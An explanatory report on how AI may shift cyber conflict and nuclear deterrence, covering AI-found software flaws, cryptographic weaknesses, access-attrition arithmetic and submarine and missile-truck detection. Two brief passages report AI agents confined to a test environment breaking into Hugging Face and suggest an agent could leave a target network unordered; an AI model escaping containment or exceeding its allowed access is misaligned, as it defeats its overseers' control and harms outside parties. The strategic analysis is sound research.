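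AI has become much better at expert-level hacking since 2025. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the best models scored near zero on expert-level hacking problems until mid-2025 but solved 60 percent of them by late fall, according to Just Security (2026). An earlier RAND study had found that AI help gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 AI had made cyberattacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

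The agents also need less supervision. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a 2025 Chinese state-sponsored campaign, but that people still made some key choices, checked for invented results and wrote the most sophisticated malware by hand. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had meant to confine to an isolated test environment had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Carrier Management (2026), the agents did in hours what would probably have taken a person weeks.

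### What AI speeds up and what stays slow

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) collected 18 arguments about whether cyberspace favors attackers or defenders, along with 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, and examined how AI might change each one. He found that AI could help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, but found no single answer on which side it would favor overall.

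AI can greatly speed up finding software flaws, working out how a program functions and writing a patch. It can't do much to speed up steps that are already fast, such as copying a file, and attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid detection. People also have to decide whom to attack, how much damage to risk and when to begin. Lohn expects these decisions to stay slow as long as people want to control what their agents do.

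If a cyber campaign takes 80 days of technical work and 20 days of approvals and coordination, making the technical work ten times faster shortens it from 100 days to 28. Even if the technical work took no time, the campaign would take 20 days. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the U.S. Air Force's cyber forces, said in August 2026 that agents had cut reconnaissance and the writing of attack code from months or years to minutes and seconds (ExecutiveGov reported the speech). A president might still take longer than that to approve a blackout of an enemy's capital.

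A government could save time by letting agents make more of these decisions. Lohn thinks governments may delegate more because they fear a rival will, even if the agents' judgment has not improved enough to justify it.

Defenders also lose time buying software, testing patches and getting permission to shut down machines. But they can run large AI models on their own computers and examine everything on the network. An intruder has to use a small model inside the network or send data out to a larger one, and either may expose the intruder.

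Attackers, however, need only one way in. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If the defender has fixed half of all weaknesses and the attacker's thousand are a random sample, the attacker can still exploit about 500. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker can exploit none. A lead in AI therefore protects a defender much better when similar models tend to find the same weaknesses.

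In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to help defenders more in contests between well-equipped states. He argues that AI models are much better at detection, which defenders need, than at deception, which attackers need. The Chinese campaign tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with only a few, mostly using known tools that a good defender would recognize. Hackers who used AI against the Mexican government stole 150 gigabytes of data, but a month earlier another group had taken more than 15 times as much without AI.

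Two cases weaken Maschmeyer's claim that AI struggles to produce original attacks. The day before his article appeared on April 8, 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also used previously unknown flaws, along with stolen passwords and keys. Maschmeyer may still be right about the most difficult targets, because neither case involved a military network whose defenders had comparable AI. His prediction also depended on defenders patching the flaws that AI finds.

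### Finding flaws and fixing them

Researchers and companies registered more than 100,000 new software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of them, a share that has remained stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which cites the security firm VulnCheck. The firm attributes most of the new discoveries to AI. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports a slightly different count of 97,664 flaws by November 14, compared with 48,150 in 2025.

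The total is a better measure of how many flaws people are finding than of how much danger those flaws pose. Most flaws enter the public lists because someone reported them, often so that the software's owner could fix them. The lists leave out flaws that a government has found and kept for its own use, and those flaws matter most in a surprise attack. The 1.4 percent also covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it is better evidence about ordinary criminals than about the most capable states.

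A stable share of a growing total still means more attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025. By mid-November 2026, the firm had already added 1,363 that year. It had counted nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, so if it used the same method throughout, the pace rose from about 80 a month in that half to about 190 a month afterward.

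Attackers are also quicker. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, another firm, says the average fell from 72 hours to 24. The two firms must be measuring different things, but both found a drop. In the same half-year, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that, so far, AI was more likely to help defenders, but he was writing before most of the later increase.

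Some equipment never gets fixed. The maker of one controller for supermarket refrigerators stopped issuing patches for it in March. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, the first attempt to exploit them came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database. Saboteurs had compromised controllers from the same product line, among other equipment, in an attack on refrigerators in some 700 French supermarkets. France blames the attack on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

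The best public record of repairs is Anthropic's ledger for Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in important software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the figures for November 2.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All reported findings | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates and withdrawn findings | 2,073 |
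| Awaiting a report to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| With maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had marked as fixed only about 4 percent of the 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

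The ledger makes repair look slower than it is, because it covers only open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and in May serious flaws that Mythos had found took about two weeks to patch on average, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

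Unrepaired flaws help a military attacker only if they are in systems that the enemy uses and the attacker can reach. A patch helps the defender only after someone installs it, which may be easy on an office laptop but not on a warship at sea or in a power plant that runs around the clock.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Some flaws take more than a patch to fix. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weak points in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The mathematics itself is at fault, so organizations have to replace the affected methods with ones based on different mathematics, which is a bigger job than fixing a mistake in one program. Mythos had earlier found a mistake of that simpler kind in the encryption library wolfSSL. It would have let an attacker impersonate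 a bank's website, and wolfSSL's developers patched it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026).

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the AI companies' discoveries a "significant threat." CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also joined two other American agencies in saying that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to existing cryptography. Both statements can be true if an attack is difficult or works only against some systems.

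| Publicly known | Not publicly known |
|---|---|
| Two companies found weaknesses separately | Which encryption methods have them |
| The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share them | How much time and computing power an attack would need |
| The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods | Whether any government has made the same discoveries |
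| The companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 | Whether anyone has used the weaknesses to read real messages |

The idea that the United States can now read its enemies' communications is speculation. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency may have wanted to keep the findings from spreading, but the request doesn't show how useful they are for spying.

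(Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the newer standards on November 30. The companies say this work is unrelated, and The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* quotes experts who consider it far from practical.)

If a state could read most of an enemy's encrypted traffic, it might learn where units were, what supplies they lacked and what terms the government would accept. AI could sort far more messages than Bletchley Park's staff could. But the state would still have to intercept the messages, and it would miss orders carried by courier. Military systems that use secret keys distributed in advance may not rely on the same mathematics. And as with the decrypts about Rommel's supply ships, someone would have to be able to act on the information.

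Forging messages could be more useful than reading them. Computers use digital signatures, which also depend on cryptography, to check that an update comes from the software's maker. An attacker who could forge signatures might pass off malware as an update and get into many machines at once. Nobody has publicly said that the new weaknesses make forgery possible. The NSA does advise prioritizing stronger signatures for firmware, the basic software inside devices, because some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the recommendations). But the threat from quantum computers would justify that advice even if the new weaknesses don't allow forgery.

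Any advantage from the weaknesses would also shrink as organizations changed their encryption. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, says 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network already has post-quantum protection. Changing the encryption does not protect messages an enemy has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. Old messages could reveal agents' names or a weapon's design, but they would seldom reveal a tank division's current location.

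### Gaining access faster than the enemy removes it

An attacker keeps losing points of access as defenders find intruders or update their systems, sometimes without knowing that anyone had broken in. Suppose an attacker has 200 points of access in an enemy's networks and loses 10 percent of the remaining ones each week. After eight weeks without replacements, about 86 are left:

200 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 86

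The attacker has to gain about 20 new points of access every week to stay at 200. More generally, the number of access points settles at the weekly gain divided by the weekly loss rate. AI can raise the gain by helping attackers find new ways in, and it can raise the loss rate by helping defenders notice intruders and close flaws.

| | Gained each week | Lost each week | Number in the long run | Average life of each |
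|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10% | 200 | 10 weeks |
| AI helps only the attacker | 60 | 10% | 600 | 10 weeks |
| AI helps only the defender | 20 | 30% | 67 | about 3 weeks |
| AI helps both equally | 60 | 30% | 200 | about 3 weeks |

In the last row, AI has tripled both rates and left the total at 200, but the attacker is worse off because a large attack needs access to particular systems on a particular day. If the attack depends on five points of access four weeks from now, the chance that all five survive is about 12 percent at the lower loss rate (0.9²⁰) and less than 0.1 percent at the higher one (0.7²⁰), assuming the losses are independent. At the higher rate, the attacker has to regain lost access quickly. Lohn thinks AI might make this possible, so that attackers could break in when they needed to instead of maintaining access in advance.

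Losses of access are rarely independent. If all 200 points of access depend on one flaw, a single patch can remove most of them. The loss rate would also jump once a large attack began, because every defender would start searching and many would disconnect. If the attacker lost half of its access each day, only one or two of the 200 points would remain after a week.

The 2026 figures suggest that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws everywhere, but has sped up repairs mainly in organizations with enough staff. A big bank with good AI defenses might remove 30 percent of intruders a week, while a small water company still removes 10 percent. Lohn observes that small organizations run much of America's critical infrastructure and would gain the most from expert AI defenders. Until they have such defenders, an attacker may find civilian networks easier to control than military ones.

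A state that leads in AI also has to choose between attack and defense. The United States and China use much of the same commercial software, so when an American company fixes a flaw in a widely used product, it protects American hospitals but also closes a way into Chinese computers that install the update. A government can keep a flaw secret to preserve its access. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so China may soon find the same flaw and use it against American networks.

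### Attacking power, finance and command together

The boldest use of this access would be to shut off an enemy's power, freeze its banks and cut its government's links with its army, all on the same day. Libicki and Gartzke argued that cyberattacks could not disarm an enemy and that their effects would wear off unless other forces exploited them. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) agree that this has been true so far, including in the Caracas raid. They attribute this to the limits of human teams, which could attack only a few targets at a time and took too long to prepare the next attack.

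Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If agents disable 30 important systems a week and engineers restore 20, the number out of service grows by 10 a week, even though none of the damage is permanent. If engineers can restore 40, each new attack causes only a short outage.

Attacking several sectors together could also slow recovery. Engineers need telephones to coordinate a power grid's restart, telephone networks need electricity, and fuel companies need working payment systems to sell diesel for backup generators. If these failures cut repairs from 20 systems a week to 10, the number out of service would grow by 20 a week instead of 10. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen to a whole country. Two of the authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive cyber agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

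AI might also make cyber threats more credible. At present, a state that reveals what it can attack helps the enemy fix the vulnerability. Lohn suggests that if attackers became good enough to regain access whatever the defender did, they could announce their targets in advance and strike anyway. The victim could protect its systems only by disconnecting them. A government facing a new blackout every week, with no prospect of stopping them, might agree to a limited demand. Lohn thinks it is far from clear that AI will give attackers such a large advantage.

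Even an attack that succeeded everywhere on the first day would face several obstacles:

- People can run some equipment by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. Lohn warns that AI may weaken this fallback, because workers lose skills they no longer use and companies may stop building manual controls.
- Defenders can disconnect important systems, and capable AI that runs locally may let more of them work without the internet. But disconnection has costs. If a railway shuts down its own scheduling system to keep hackers out, its trains may be as late as if the hackers had attacked it.
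- The victim can escalate. In 2022 the United States refused to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, citing non-nuclear capabilities that could inflict "strategic-level damage". Cutting a nuclear power's command links would be especially dangerous, because its leaders might think an attack on their nuclear forces was next.
- The attacker has networks of its own to defend. The victim may copy its methods, or capture an AI agent and turn it against its owner. The attack may also spread by accident, as NotPetya did to Russian companies, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that an agent could leave the target network without anyone ordering it to.

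Cutting off an enemy's command may even delay peace, because a government that can't reach its troops can't order them to stop fighting. In August 1945 the Japanese emperor announced the surrender by radio, and Japanese armies across Asia obeyed. If the Allies had destroyed his communications first, they might have had to defeat many of those armies one by one.

Bombing civilians has rarely coerced their government, and a long blackout would probably turn much of the public's anger against the attacker. Disabling military transport and command is more likely to work, particularly if the enemy's plan depends on speed. An army crossing a sea needs its ships, fuel and ammunition in the right order, and a week of confusion in port could make it miss good weather or lose surprise. If that persuaded its leaders to call off the invasion, the cyberattack would have ended or prevented a war through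 coercion by denial. The leaders would also have to believe that the cyberattacker could cause the same confusion next time.

CSIS explored the opposite case, an attack meant to slow a defender, in an exercise with members of Congress in July 2026. *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, which was set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The players divided a limited number of tokens among ten kinds of target, including ports, railways and logistics software. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while rail and air transport continued. When the Americans strengthened the main transport hubs, the agent returned to the ports but also attacked the software and service companies that connect them, and later the data planners use to schedule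 cargo.

The exercise couldn't test whether real hackers would get in, because each side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other. It is more useful for understanding the purpose of such an attack, which would be to delay American forces. Each day that troops and ammunition waited for ships would give Beijing another day to move against Taiwan. If the Chinese navy and army were not ready to use that time, the ports would reopen and the American forces would sail a few days late.

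## AI sensors and the survival of nuclear forces

To impose its terms on a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon that could be used to retaliate, at almost the same moment. No other step from an AI lead to victory requires such complete success. A cyberattack that closes half of an enemy's ports can still delay its army, but an attack that destroys half of its nuclear weapons leaves the attacker facing the other half, and one missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

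In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether AI could let a country prevent nuclear retaliation. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, they said an attacker could try to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, cut the links between leaders and weapons, or shoot down the missiles in flight. They think deterrence will probably survive all three, but they are less sure if AI improves extremely fast.

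### Silos, trucks and submarines

| Where the missile is | What protects it | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| In a silo | Concrete and steel | Very accurate warheads, since the location is known |
| On a truck | Movement, camouflage and decoys | A position only minutes old |
| On a submarine | Quietness and the size of the ocean | A continuous track, or a very recent position |

The United States has silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

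AI could help an attacker search for hidden weapons by combining faint signals from many sensors, picking out missile trucks in satellite images, and steering large numbers of underwater drones. It would help little with silos, because the attacker already knows where they are.

### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors

The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy predates the current AI boom. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making hardened shelters and concealment less effective. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.)

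They used unclassified models and geographic analysis. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent, according to the authors' own summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. (Inside Science, reporting before publication, gave 80 percent.) They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. Simple arithmetic shows how much the accuracy matters, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently:

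| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left of 200, one warhead each | Silos left of 200, two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 182 | 166 |
| 80% | 40 | 8 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 |

Even in the last case, the chance that no silo survives is only about 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰). The defender may also launch its missiles before the attacking warheads land.

Lieber and Press assessed concealment by comparing the sensors used in the 1991 war, when the coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, with the radar satellites, drones and ground sensors available by 2017. They also pointed out that arsenals had shrunk since the Cold War, which left fewer targets. They expected the strongest countries to keep forces that could survive a disarming strike, while weaker countries with small arsenals would struggle to do so.

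Lieber and Press had weaker evidence on submarines. The United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, but those boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

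### Searching the ocean

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) estimated how long it would take to find five Russian or Chinese submarines in about 3 million square kilometers of sea. He made the generous assumptions that ten American attack submarines would search, that each would detect everything within 10 kilometers, and that there would be no false alarms or interference. He also assumed that the Americans would know which fifth of the area each target was in, so two hunters could search each part.

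Two hunters moving at 10 kilometers an hour cover 400 square kilometers an hour and search their area of 600,000 square kilometers in about 63 days, which is long enough to find a submarine that stays still. A moving submarine may enter water they have already searched, so they need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding it. They have only about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) of finding all five submarines by then, and they also have to keep following the ones they have already found.

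A single sighting of a submarine soon loses its value. After three hours at 10 knots, the submarine may be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles (π × 30²). Suppose a nuclear warhead could destroy any submarine within 3 nautical miles, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Time since the sighting | Area to search, square nautical miles | Warheads needed, at least |
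|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 79 | 3 |
| 3 hours | 2,800 | 100 |
| 24 hours | 181,000 | 6,400 |

The delay between detecting a submarine and striking it includes the flight of the attacking missile, which could take most of the first half hour. Halving the delay reduces the area the submarine could have reached to a quarter, so faster analysis of sensor data would help an attacker a great deal if the sensors had found the submarine.

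Combining sensors can also help detect submarines. Suppose a patch of sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a submarine, and four sensors each give a reading that is three times as likely when a submarine is there as when it isn't. If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance rises to about 0.8 percent. With eight such sensors, it reaches about 40 percent. But a shoal of fish or a decoy may cause false readings in several sensors at once, and then the extra sensors add much less.

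False alarms also limit what software can do. A more sensitive detector picks up fainter submarines but also registers more random noise as submarines. The tracking program then links these false detections into plausible routes. Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI can move that limit by sorting signals better, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone.

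The defender also searches for the submarines hunting its own. Stefanick notes that Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions" near home, where they can use seabed sensors, aircraft and mines. If an American submarine is three times as likely each day to meet one of these sensors as to find its target, the defenders have a three in four chance of detecting it first.

American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometers to hide in. Small underwater drones lack the endurance to follow them for months, so one drone would have to hand over the pursuit to another. Stefanick calculated that, if drones could signal each other over 10 kilometers, covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 of them at sea, with many more under repair or in transit. A loud signal would also reveal the drones to the submarine.

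*Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, from the Center for Maritime Strategy, argues that drones are a more serious threat because submarines have trouble hearing them and engineers can improve them faster than they can improve crewed vessels. Cheaper drones would make Stefanick's 100,000 drones more affordable, but an attacker would still need about that many without better communications.

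Satellites could search more water. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations that use radar to spot a submarine's wake and lasers to find submarines down to 200 meters. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects underwater drones to follow the submarines that the satellites find. Stefanick had already examined both methods. Radar is most likely to detect a submarine moving fast near the surface, but missile submarines patrol slowly at depth. Clouds block lasers and cover half to four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait, and floating decoys could cause false detections.

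The newest technical study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), reaches much the same conclusion. It compared the main technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar was likely to improve detection. The improvement would be gradual. According to an MIT summary of a talk by Sanchez, quantum sensors and more advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection now, while satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. By contrast, CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* argues that quantum sensors could defeat weapons that depend on stealth. But Stefanick found that a submarine's magnetic field is detectable only at close range, so even a much better magnetic sensor might have to be near its target.

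Sanchez judged the AI methods by unclassified research, so he might have missed a secret breakthrough. Neither he nor Stefanick can rule out a method that nobody has thought of, and people who expect superintelligence are counting on such a method. But if it needed sensors all over the ocean, someone would have to build and place them, and other countries would probably notice.

### Tracking missile trucks

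Mobile missiles on land look more vulnerable to AI. Intelligence agencies already collect more images and intercepted signals than analysts can study. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training software to recognize them. A nuclear warhead can destroy trucks over a wide area, so the software only has to narrow down their locations enough for the attacker's warheads to cover the area that remains.

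Satellites are also passing overhead more often. Yang reports in *A Quick Look at North Korea* that South Korea plans to have about 40 very small satellites by 2030, enough to observe any part of the Korean Peninsula at least every 30 minutes. A truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could still travel up to 20 kilometers between passes, but it would have to stay on passable ground and find somewhere to hide.

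The defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani, drawing on work by the analyst Thomas MacDonald, mentions nets over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites. Crews can also wait in tunnels and move in short bursts. If a country with 100 launchers builds 400 convincing decoys, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has to hit 500 targets, which would take 1,000 warheads at two per target. The defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's to do this, just as al Qaeda's fighters did not need better sensors than the Americans to hide from them.

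These measures help only if the defender takes them in time. New sensors in the ocean would be visible, but Winter-Levy points out that a country could suddenly get better at analyzing images it already collects without anyone else knowing. Its rival might leave its launchers on familiar roads, believing they were safe. For a country that depends heavily on mobile missiles, this is a more plausible danger than an ocean where submarines can't hide.

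### Geist on deception and computing

Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help a force hide at least as much as it helps an enemy find it. Software could plan decoys, false signals and movements to mislead a particular enemy's sensors. The later RAND study of hiding and finding also predicted that AI would improve both.

Geist also thinks parts of the finder's problem may be too hard for any computer. If a satellite detects 10 similar trucks on one pass and 10 trucks in different places on a later pass, there are 3,628,800 (10!) ways to match the two sets. With 20 trucks, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Computers can quickly find the best match between two passes, but no known method is always fast for three or more.

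An imperfect answer may be enough, as with RAND's similar point about combining sensor data, and Winter-Levy hesitates to go as far as Geist. Geist's argument is stronger on deception. If 10 trucks enter a tunnel and 10 identical ones come out, several ways of matching the trucks that left to those that entered may fit the evidence equally well, and a faster computer cannot determine which is correct.

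### Counting the survivors

Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, and each outcome is independent of the others. On average, five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the targets are instead ten submarines with the same odds, the chance that none survives is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰).

| Weapons to destroy | Chance that none survives, at 95% each | Success rate needed per weapon for a 90% chance that none survives |
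|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.9% |

A small force is easier to destroy completely. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker that could reliably find that boat and strike the others in port could destroy the whole force.

According to a Chinese study led by Meng Hao, an engineer at a helicopter research institute, AI could cut a submarine's chance of surviving a hunt to 5 percent (Chen, *South China Morning Post*, 2025). Searching a whole ocean for missile submarines is much harder, but even if the same figure held there, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten survived.

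The launchers' fates may not be independent. Suppose a new method has a 95 percent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 5 percent chance of finding none because one trick fools every sensor. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is 95 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if their fates were independent. In the other 5 percent of cases, all 100 survive, and the attacker has started a nuclear war with an enemy that can still fire its whole arsenal.

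An attacker can reduce this risk by using several kinds of sensor that fail for different reasons, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all. Jamming a shared communications network might still disable them together.

### How much retaliation deters?

Most academic experts think the exact number of weapons matters little, because a few survivors are enough to deter an attack. If AI let the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's warheads, the remaining 10 percent could still devastate American cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defense research institute NIDS, describes a more optimistic view, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation may be enough.

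American policy has long favored "damage limitation", which means planning to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible even if some survive. Its supporters point out that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think that a country able to limit damage can make more credible threats. If so, AI sensors could give a country more bargaining power even if it couldn't destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike.

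That power would depend on what was at stake. A leader who might risk two cities to prevent an attack on the homeland would probably not risk them to change another country's government, while the threatened country would be fighting for survival. Winter-Levy calls this a "balance of nerves". He notes that the United States and South Korea have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to make it give up things it cares about.

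*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons would only give a country more time. A country with its own strong AI, such as China, could use that time to improve its forces, while one without it would fall further behind until its government collapsed or its rivals overpowered it. The essay uses the Soviet collapse as an example of a superpower losing without a military defeat. But Soviet nuclear weapons protected the country from invasion throughout, and North Korea's government has survived extreme economic weakness for decades.

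### An attack without a rehearsal

A country could test part of a first strike in peacetime by predicting where a submarine was and checking the prediction when it returned to port. In the Cold War, the American admiral David Jeremiah was confident that the US Navy knew where every Soviet missile submarine was, at sea or in port. The United States still did not attack, though the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land.

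Peacetime tests would not show how the enemy would behave in a war. It might release decoys it had kept secret, jam satellites or send its submarines somewhere new. Nobody could practice destroying all the real targets at once. Simulations could combine the steps of an attack, but they would depend on what the attacker already knew about the enemy's secrets.

Even without these problems, an attacker would need a great many tests to be confident enough. A 90 percent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers requires a failure rate of about one in a thousand per launcher, if failures are independent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, the attacker would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure.

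Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported locations for all of China's nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026) describes "trust gaps", periods in which a technology is better than people believe. A president might therefore ignore a system that worked. The opposite mistake, trusting a system that did not work, could kill millions of people.

New nuclear weapons may remove one reason not to attack, the high death toll. Lieber and Press argue that very accurate nuclear weapons could destroy military targets with almost no radioactive fallout. Pimpale thinks that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and that leaders might find this acceptable. But any enemy weapons that survived the strike would be as deadly as before.

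### Disabling nuclear command

An attacker might stop the enemy's leaders from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, aircraft and radio stations. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or break into computer networks. It would not help much against bunkers 700 meters underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit.

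Cyberattacks are the hardest part to assess. The attacker would need to keep its access to several secret networks until the right moment. If the defenders discover that access, they may think a nuclear attack has begun. Parts of the system may also use separate software or no digital technology.

Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was destroyed.

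Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be more useful for delaying a response. Even a few hours of confusion could give an attacker time to find more submarines and trucks. The submarines and trucks would move during those hours, so the attacker would also need to keep tracking them.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defense could make an imperfect first strike good enough. Suppose an enemy has 300 warheads. If an attack destroys 90 percent of them and defenses stop 90 percent of the rest, three get through. If the attack and the defenses are each only 70 percent effective, 27 get through.

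A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the defense has to detect the launch, predict the path and hit warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Cheap decoys can fly alongside them. AI could calculate paths faster and recognize some decoys, but its training data would come partly from missile tests, and the enemy could change the decoys or stage misleading tests.

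Pimpale expects the largest gains to come from cheaper equipment. In his example, a $10 million interceptor cannot compete with a $1 million missile, but an AI leader might build interceptors for $100,000 each. He argues that much of the cost of aerospace equipment is research, design and paperwork. For instance, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

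A cost comparison between interceptors and missiles should include how many interceptors the defender needs for each missile. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to hit a missile just after launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million.

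The same interceptors could stop another missile launched later or from somewhere else, but many missiles launched together from one area would overwhelm them. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in space, but at 1,600 for each missile, 32,000 could stop at most 20 launched together. Interceptors that strike later in the flight can protect against missiles from a wider area, but they have to deal with the decoys.

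A country could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government might smuggle a bomb into an enemy's port.

### Acting before it is too late

In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive an attack, so that neither would have a strong reason to strike first. AI could weaken that restraint even if no disarming strike were possible, because governments act on what they fear an enemy might soon be able to do.

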